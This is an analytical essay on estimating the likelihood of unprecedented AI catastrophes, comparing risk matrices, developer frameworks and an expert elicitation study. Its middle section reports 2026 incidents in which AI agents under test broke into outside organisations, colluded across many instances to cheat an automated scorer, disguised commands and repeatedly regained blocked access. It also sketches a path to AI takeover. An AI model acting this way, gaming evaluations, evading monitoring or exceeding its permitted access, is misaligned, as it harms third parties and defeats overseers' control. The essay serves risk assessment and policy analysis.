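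Anthropic's February report also rated the risk from models that automate research and development as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The two "very low" ratings look the same to a reader, although METR accepted one and found the case for the other inadequate. A confidence rating, like those in the UK register, would have shown readers the difference.

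By August, Anthropic had turned its case into eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving signs that people would notice. Other claims are that the models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any remaining misalignment, and that it is enough to consider the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic chose. These routes include quietly doing poor work on safety research, tampering with the training of future models, and a model copying itself out of the company's control.

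The account by thezvi suggests that these claims alone would still have supported "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. He agrees with the rating but finds several claims too confident. For example, he doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it says, because it discovered break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed old evaluation records.

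Anthropic raised its rating before any catastrophe had happened, which an assessor using the oil industry's matrix could not have done. But a reader can't tell from the change in rating whether the estimated risk doubled or rose fiftyfold.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Raising a rating because of uncertainty may look like mere caution, but there is a mathematical reason for it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses safety arguments for events with tiny probabilities and huge stakes, such as the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. An argument that a catastrophe has a one in a million chance gives the probability only if the argument is sound. The full probability also includes the case where it isn't:

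P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

For illustration, suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 0.000099%, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01%. The total is roughly 1 in 9,900, about 99% of which comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

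Refining the argument barely lowers the total risk, which includes the risk if the reasoning is wrong. If more careful work within the same reasoning cut its estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the total would only fall from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000. Lowering it further requires checking whether the reasoning is sound, for example by having outsiders look for flaws in it or by adding a second argument that rests on different assumptions. NASA's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a Shuttle had this weakness, because the chance that the worksheets behind it were wrong was much higher than 1 in 100,000.

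The formula fits Anthropic's August rating well. According to thezvi, Anthropic notes that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, and that it is concerned it may have misjudged those capabilities. The following numbers are invented, and Anthropic has published nothing like them. Suppose the whole case for "very low" has a 95% chance of being sound, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if it is sound and 10% if it is flawed. The total risk is about 0.51%, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the case is flawed. If some incidents then raise that chance to 10%, the total roughly doubles, to about 1%, even though every argument for "very low" still stands.

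The more claims a case needs, the more ways it can fail. If it needed seven independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, all seven would hold only about 70% of the time. Anthropic's claims are probably not independent, since several depend on the first. That makes it more likely that they all hold, but also that several fail at once.

Safety cases can also be wrong because of ordinary factual mistakes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anyone who judged the risk in those months by assuming the filters covered all traffic would have been relying on a false assumption, even if their reasoning was sound.

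The possibility of a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make everything look dangerous, because the second product multiplies the chance that the argument is wrong by the chance of catastrophe if it is. For electric toothbrushes, the chance of catastrophe is practically zero even if the argument fails, because nobody had a reason to fear them before hearing it. The rating for powerful AI therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe seems without the developer's reassurance. Someone who puts that chance at one in a billion can accept "very low" even with a shaky argument, while someone who puts it at 10% needs an extremely solid one.

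### Acting without a likelihood

A developer can avoid estimating how likely harm is by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. Testers can measure a model's abilities even if nobody has ever used such abilities to cause a catastrophe.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is built this way. Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each outcome it works out threat scenarios that could lead there, then the abilities a model would need to play a part, and then tests for those abilities. The results, measured before any safeguards, put the model at one of three levels:

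| Level | Test | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Meta deploys it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Meta continues development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

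Meta does not require an estimate of whether an attack will come once a year or once a century. It counts a model as critical if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the danger. This includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound". Once the other conditions hold, a lack of knowledge leads to the highest rating, whereas on the oil industry's matrix it leads to the lowest.

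Meta handles loss of control in a similarly practical way. It looks at two abilities people would have to lose first, evaluating a model's safety before deployment and monitoring its behaviour in operation. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow, many of which it considers unforeseeable, but assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended. This removes the step for which there is least evidence and gives officials who are unsure how to describe loss of control a scenario they could test for, though a critic may find the assumption too pessimistic.

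However, all of this applies only to dangers on Meta's list. Meta includes a risk only if it can identify a causal path to the catastrophe and simulate at least one scenario along it. The outcome must also be catastrophic, impossible at present without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta therefore leaves out dangers that nobody can yet describe well enough to simulate, though it says it will research some of them. The UK register also excludes risks with too little evidence to assess.

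Likelihood still plays a part. "Substantially contribute" is a matter of judgment, and deciding whether risk is at "acceptable levels" for continued development requires some idea of how large the risk is. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, so the people who decide how dangerous the model is work for the company that wants to use it.

### Limits on risk and the temptation to estimate low

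The alternative is to set a limit on acceptable risk and compare an estimate with it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this limit a risk threshold and examine whether AI companies should use one. Other industries already use them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

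The main appeal of a risk threshold is that it concerns harm, which is what people care about. A capability threshold might guard against an ability that turns out to be harmless, or be much stricter for one danger than for another. If a company measures cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, it can focus its safety effort where it does the most good. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk emerged was acceptable, and it leaves companies free to find the best way to meet the limit.

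The main limitation, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that the risks are hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, models of how harm might come about are underdeveloped, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. AI also has so many uses that someone has to decide which consequences to count. Regulators also disagree widely on how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries and countries range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year.

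The most important objection for unprecedented events is about incentives. If a company may release a model only when its estimated risk is below 1%, everyone involved wants an estimate below 1%. When experts honestly disagree and give estimates from 0.1% to 10%, the company can get a low one without lying, by choosing its experts or preferring one risk model to another. There are no past occurrences to show that the estimate is too low. Koessler and colleagues note that companies could use the uncertainty to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

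The scope of an estimate can also lower it. A threshold that covers only the next 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. Splitting an accident into separate hazards can also make the risk look lower, unless the limit for each hazard is reduced to match. US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. A company that applied the 1 in 10,000 limit to each hazard separately could accept three times the total risk.

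A similar problem arises when a company counts only the risk it adds. That is often the right measure for dangers such as cyberattacks, which exist without AI. But if companies assume that competitors have already released similar models, each can find that its own model adds almost nothing, even as the total risk rises. Anthropic's August report estimates both the absolute risk and the added risk, which thezvi welcomes.

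Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest dividing a danger into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much an AI system helps with the idea, another with acquiring the material, and others with producing, preparing and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but small biases still compound. If each of the five steps really has a 50% chance of success, the attack has a 3.1% chance. If all five assessors lean slightly towards a reassuring answer and say 40%, the estimate falls to 1.0%.

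As a compromise, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them with a model of how harm could happen to identify which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They warn that ignoring likelihood altogether can make capability thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to a model or society may have improved its defences. They would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

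I think this is probably right for now, though capability thresholds also have an incentive problem. A company under pressure to release a model can reword the threshold instead of lowering an estimate. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects any leading developer to adjust its rules if a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless. Rewording is easier to detect, though, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, whereas quietly lowering an estimate from 2% to 0.9% leaves no trace.

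### What the EU accepts

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and they may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format.

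The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix entry that gives a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. A number like NVIDIA's 16 and a word like Anthropic's "low" would therefore both fit the format. A company may state a single-event probability with its uncertainty, but it doesn't have to. One developer could therefore write "unlikely" for a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and another for a 15% chance, and a regulator comparing the two entries would see no difference.

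## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: from no precedent to several

As of 10 July 2026, no AI developer had publicly reported that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation during a test. By 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each reported at least one such break-in. The dates of many of these break-ins are known, as are the dates when the public learned of them, so the case shows what changes a rating based on precedent.

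The event type here is an AI agent under test entering an outside organisation's systems without authorisation. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on a computer in many steps with little supervision. A broader definition would already have had a precedent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a series of break-ins. People chose the targets of those break-ins, unlike in the 2026 cases.

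### Eight dated cases

Most of the cases began in tests of how well a model can hack. In a "capture the flag" exercise, testers hide a piece of data on a computer in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

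Google's three cases also happened in tests run by Irregular, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). In one case the Gemini model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used login details it found in public.

OpenAI's agents went further. In May they flooded RubyGems, a service where programmers share code, with malicious packages, and RubyGems closed registration for four days. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents had been assigned to fill in spreadsheets and write reports, and used RubyGems as a makeshift web browser. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep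 apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

| Cases | When they happened | When the public learned that AI was responsible | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
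| Google, three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | From 11 May | 11 September | Four months |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | Three to ten days |

Other cases have no firm date or may not count as break-ins. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in on 9 September. OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki in May, mostly to trade tips on cheating in their tasks, but it's debatable whether posting on a wiki counts as entering its owner's systems.

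The delay was short only where the victim noticed an intruder and recognised it as an AI agent. Hugging Face did both. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. RubyGems noticed at once, and a member of its security team announced a major attack on 12 May (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). But for four months this precedent was recorded as an ordinary attack by unknown people.

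### The rating on 10 July and on 30 September

On 10 July, an assessor using the oil industry's five-column scale would have had to choose "never heard of in the industry". On 30 September, a developer with no case of its own would have moved up two columns, because the event had happened more than once that year in the industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have moved up three, because it had happened more than once in their own organisations. Six of the eight cases happened in test environments run by Irregular, and if those environments count as one location, the rating there is the top one, "more than once per year at the location".

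The rating is less settled under NIST's frequency bands. Eight cases in the four months from April to July amount to 24 a year, which is High. Counting the same eight over the twelve months to September gives a rate of eight a year, which is Moderate. An assessor relying on the public record on 10 July would have rated the likelihood Very Low.

That rating was wrong when the assessor wrote it. At least five of the eight cases had already happened: Google's three, the RubyGems attack and the earliest of Anthropic's. Similar but smaller break-ins had happened months before OpenAI (2026) called the Hugging Face attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July and Hugging Face's chief executive called it "possibly the first of its kind". The attack may still have been unprecedented in scale.

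Incident databases can repeat the error by dating incidents to their disclosure. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed its cases. Monthly counts based on such dates would be too low for April and too high for July.

The delay also lowers the count for the most recent months. If a typical case takes four months to surface, the record on 30 September is nearly complete for April and nearly empty for August, even if break-ins happen at a constant rate. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem in counts of recent infections by estimating what share of cases is normally reported within a given number of days. The AI cases were too few, and their delays too varied, ranging from days to months, for anyone to estimate that share with confidence.

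### Why the count jumped

The number of cases on the public record is the product of three factors:

known cases = test runs × chance of a break-in per run × share of break-ins that someone finds and makes public

The count of known break-ins can rise for three reasons, which have different implications. If the chance of a break-in per test run rose, the models or their surroundings became more dangerous. If only the number of test runs rose, each run is as safe as before, but there are more of them. If only the share of break-ins made public rose, the danger has not changed.

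Reporting explains most of the jump between July and September. A break-in from May cannot be the result of more testing in August. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its old test records, and it found all three of its cases within two days. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, connected RubyGems to AI agents. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, yet Google confirmed its cases only after a newspaper had reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google saw no misalignment and no need for public disclosure because the break-ins had not harmed the companies and the model stopped each time it realised the target was real. NASA had similarly kept its record of engine failures clean by counting only blades that broke completely.

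The number of tests also matters in explaining why the break-ins started in the spring. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has added more sets since. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that did 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of at least one incident, and one that did 100,000 runs would have an 88% chance. A small developer could therefore rate such an incident "never heard of" even if its danger per run were the same as a large developer's.

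Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, however. The usual 95% range for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the data are consistent with anything from one incident per 16,000 runs to one per 228,000. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although four runs of the same exercise produced one of the incidents. And it averages over runs with and without an open connection. An assessor would want to know the chance of a break-in once the connection is open, which is presumably far higher, but Anthropic gives no count of those runs.

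The evidence is mixed on whether the models themselves became more dangerous. The Claude and Gemini break-ins used simple means such as weak passwords, so somewhat older models could probably have done the same if testers had left them connected. Six of the eight cases came from a shared fault that Irregular says it has fixed. Behaviour may have improved, since Anthropic's oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

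The Hugging Face attack is different because the agents got out by finding and combining previously unknown flaws in several systems, not through an open connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of their tasks during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training then rewarded this behaviour. This is good evidence that the danger rose, at least for that model. The test conditions mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Many were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

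### Warnings without a likelihood

Several people had foreseen something like the July attack, or could have. In 2024, OpenAI described a capture-the-flag test of its o1 model in which the target computer failed to start, and the model got the data anyway through a badly configured part of the test system. This small escape stayed within OpenAI's own systems. Before the July attack, the UK's AI Security Institute had also found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations.

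No published assessment seems to have given a likelihood for the July attack itself. The closest was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to go rogue on a small scale, meaning that a group of them would keep working with nobody aware of it. The July attack began in much that way. But "plausibly" is not a probability, and the conclusion concerned agents inside the companies, not break-ins elsewhere. Anthropic's "very low" ratings from February concerned catastrophes, so a break-in that did little damage could not prove them wrong.

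OpenAI had more direct warnings. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and on 26 May one reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the store, and by 4 July their activity had put it out of service. The security staff who responded on 5 July blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the store, but their leaders didn't know about the agents' messages or what they meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained access to both the message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signals the company failed to act on. An assessor at OpenAI whose scale did not depend on precedent could have raised the rating in May, because by then agents had already completed the first steps of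 a break-in.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores a close call

Nuclear safety has a method for assessing precursors, which are events that complete only part of the chain leading to a worse accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) most wants to prevent core damage, in which reactor fuel overheats and begins to melt. Core damage is too rare for the NRC to estimate its likelihood reliably by counting past cases, so since 1979 the agency has run a programme that looks for precursors and estimates how close each one came to core damage.

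Analysts begin with the reports that plant operators must file on failures and unplanned shutdowns. They take a risk model of the plant, which lists the chains of failures that could end in core damage and the probability of each step. They then set whatever failed in the real event to "failed", leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and recalculate. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core:

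P(core damage | what actually failed)

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. Analysts treat both failures as certain. To use invented figures, if the other generator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and operators would then have a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. It would have been much lower in the same storm if both generators had started. For a fault that goes unnoticed while nothing else goes wrong, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

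The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the added chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The core was undamaged, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

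Adding up the events' conditional probabilities gives an estimate of the expected number of accidents in a period, even if none occurred. This is much more informative than a count of zero. Eight events at 1 in 10,000 each add up to 0.0008 expected accidents, and eight at 1 in 100 add up to 0.08.

### What the method would need for AI

Engineers can define core damage by temperature, but an AI catastrophe has no agreed definition, and the chain of events from a break-in to one is largely conjecture. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity by one of METR's investigators, describes one possible chain. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer and more capable models. They take control as the company hands them more of its work. Governments and armed forces that had come to depend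 on these AI systems would then be exposed.

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a precursor estimate, but it describes how far events had moved toward a takeover, not how likely one was. If a catastrophe requires ten safeguards to fail and five have failed, events are halfway there, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the other five. It is 1 in 100,000 if each of them fails one time in ten, and 59% if each fails nine times in ten.

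An analyst would therefore need to know which safeguards failed, which held and how strong the remaining ones were. The Hugging Face case is the best documented of the eight, but the answers are incomplete even there. OpenAI says that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July and doesn't know why. If a safeguard ended them, it counts in the calculation as a barrier that held. If they ran out of time, the attack ended partly by luck, and a longer test might have gone further.

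OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. None of these protections was running in the July test. The figures also come from replaying an attack that OpenAI already understood, and agents that tried to hide might be harder to stop. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although only on a small scale and to fool the scorer. Records of agent failures may therefore be less reliable than the equipment records nuclear analysts use.

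The method also depends on full reporting, including of minor incidents. US plants have to report, whereas AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to do so. Google's harmless break-ins are exactly the kind of event a precursor programme is meant to collect. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the root causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. METR's own inquiry was narrower. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's internal systems and OpenAI's response, so the investigation of one chain of events was divided between investigators.

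### What a small break-in implies about a catastrophe

After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did establish that "the risk is no longer hypothetical". That is right for break-ins by agents under test, but it doesn't extend to a catastrophe, which would need further steps that none of the eight cases included.

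How much a small event should change someone's estimate of a large one depends on what they expected beforehand. In an invented example, pessimists give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within some period, and optimists give it 0.01%. Someone who thinks the pessimists have a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the optimists, would put the overall risk at about 1%. If a small break-in then happens, and pessimists had given it a 90% chance and optimists 60% because careless test setups are common in any world, the probability that the pessimists are right rises only from 10% to 14%, and the overall risk to about 1.4%. If the optimists had instead given the break-in a 1% chance because they trusted the isolation of test systems, the probability that the pessimists are right rises to 91%, and the overall risk to about 9%.

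The same break-in can be almost uninformative or very alarming, depending on how likely people thought it was beforehand, and nobody published those predictions. An optimist can now say that a few leaks were to be expected, and a pessimist can say that the developers had been sure their isolation would hold. There would be less room for these after-the-fact interpretations if either side had written down a probability in June.

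The mild damage is only weakly reassuring. It was small partly because the agents were just trying to get a passing score and, in one case, a few public web pages. Cotra notes that they made little effort to hide from people and could easily have made more. A future group of agents with a different aim could go further, and if it hid well, there might be no smaller event on record beforehand to raise the likelihood rating.

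## Asking 272 experts for the probability of AI catastrophes

Between September and November 2025, researchers led by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by September 2030. These catastrophes would be much worse than the AI break-ins of 2026, for which nobody had published a probability beforehand. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports the results. The study used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The experts gave probabilities for single events, so they could rate an unprecedented event without first finding a frequency for it.

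### Who the experts were and what they rated

The researchers emailed people from a list of conference attendees and authors, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and opened a public form where people could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited from the list or by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 79% of the panel worked in North America or Europe, and nine members worked for companies that build the most advanced AI.

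The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning. In September the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October and November they saw charts of the panel's answers and unsigned comments, and could revise their own ratings. Revision lets experts who misread a definition correct their answers, and anonymity keeps a famous expert's name from swaying the group. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

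The experts rated 24 domains of risk from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The domains range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each domain, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity:

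| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

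Eight more columns covered other harms, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, privacy and democracy. The top level in the democracy column was global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

Dividing points among severity levels preserves information that a likelihood band loses. An expert who thinks substantial harm is most likely can still put five points on catastrophe, whereas someone filling in a risk matrix usually picks one severity and one likelihood.

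The experts answered twice for each domain, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept both descriptions short to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

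### The results

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. The researchers give exact figures for the five domains with the highest average severity:

| Domain | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
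| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system acting against its developers' wishes. With mitigations, the estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no domain fell below 5%.

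The researchers warn against reading these figures as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because they didn't ask the experts for that probability. For someone who held all 24 beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, if the other catastrophes happened only in worlds where dangerous capabilities also caused one. It would be over 90% if the domains were independent. But the domains overlap a lot (an AI system that helps build a biological weapon belongs in at least two), so the combined chance should be well below that.

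The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied much more widely. About 120 experts claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities, so an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their average implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. A typical member could have given a much lower figure than the average. For example, a hypothetical panel in which 70% of members said 5% and the other 30% said 60% would have an average of 21.5% and about the same standard deviation.

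Experts' written comments show this disagreement. One put 40 points on catastrophe from governance failure, while another doubted that any AI tool could yet form its own goals. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about how many points to put on the top level, especially in domains with no historical rates.

The experts also rated who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. They judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

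### A catastrophe can happen without any deaths

A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The scale therefore puts that loss in the same category as a million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death. Few people would accept the two as equivalent. The researchers say that the thresholds in different columns may not match, and that experts may have concentrated on the harms easiest to quantify.

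They had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot with six experts, because estimates of the yearly damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, were already above $10 billion. The increase left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for Severe and too small for Catastrophic.

Even the higher threshold may not exclude ordinary losses that build up over time. One expert commented that AI-enabled financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The threshold was $100 billion, or $20 billion a year for five years, so the expert had probably counted accumulated losses instead of a single event. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain by 2030. If one expert in ten read the scale this way and put nearly all their points on the top level, the average for that domain would rise by almost ten percentage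 points.

Another expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would also count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole flourished. The researchers asked for one set of points per domain, covering all ten kinds of harm, so the estimates for deaths can't be separated from those for financial losses. The finding of at least 10% in 18 domains therefore doesn't mean that the panel saw a 10% chance of a million deaths in each.

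### The same risks on a scale based on precedent

No AI system has killed a million people, so oil industry assessors rating the likelihood of that outcome in each of the 24 domains would put all 24 in the column for events "never heard of in the industry". But the experts' average estimates differ between domains, which gives a planner some idea of where to start.

If assessors rated financial losses instead, a scale based on precedent would rank fraud and cyberattacks above dangerous capabilities and misalignment, because fraud and cyberattacks already cause large losses every year and the other two have no comparable record. The panel ranked dangerous capabilities highest. Either order could be right, but the panel could consider what future systems will be able to do, which a scale based on precedent leaves out.

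Eliciting a probability doesn't remove the problem if someone then enters the number on a frequency scale. A 21.5% chance over five years corresponds to a constant rate of once in about 21 years. The scales covered earlier would rate it as follows:

| Scale | Band for a 21.5% chance over five years |
| --- | --- |
| NIST's frequency wording | Very Low, the lowest |
| Digital.govt.nz's timeframes | Almost never, the lowest |
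| UK National Risk Register, for accidents | High, the second highest |
| *MIL-STD-882E*, if five years is the system's working life | Frequent, the highest for a hazard |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. That is true of frameworks with numerical limits, but an organisation using NIST's frequency bands would put that probability in the lowest band.

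MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the 24 risks by severity and likelihood, much like a risk matrix. But it marks each risk as a point, with a line from its position under business as usual to its position with mitigations. The points show the difference between a 6% risk and a 20% one, which a matrix may hide by putting both in the same likelihood band.

Several of the domains, such as inequality and power centralisation, are what the UK government calls chronic risks, which it does not score. The experts did give them probabilities, though it is less clear what would count as the event. Unlike an explosion, a gradual concentration of power may never have a date, and two people could disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened.

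### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers

The most detailed case against using figures like these in policy is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It predates the Delphi study and concerns human extinction, a far higher threshold than $100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts in private decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must give them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. A probability can provide one only if the forecaster can explain where it came from. They examine three possible sources: past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's own judgment.

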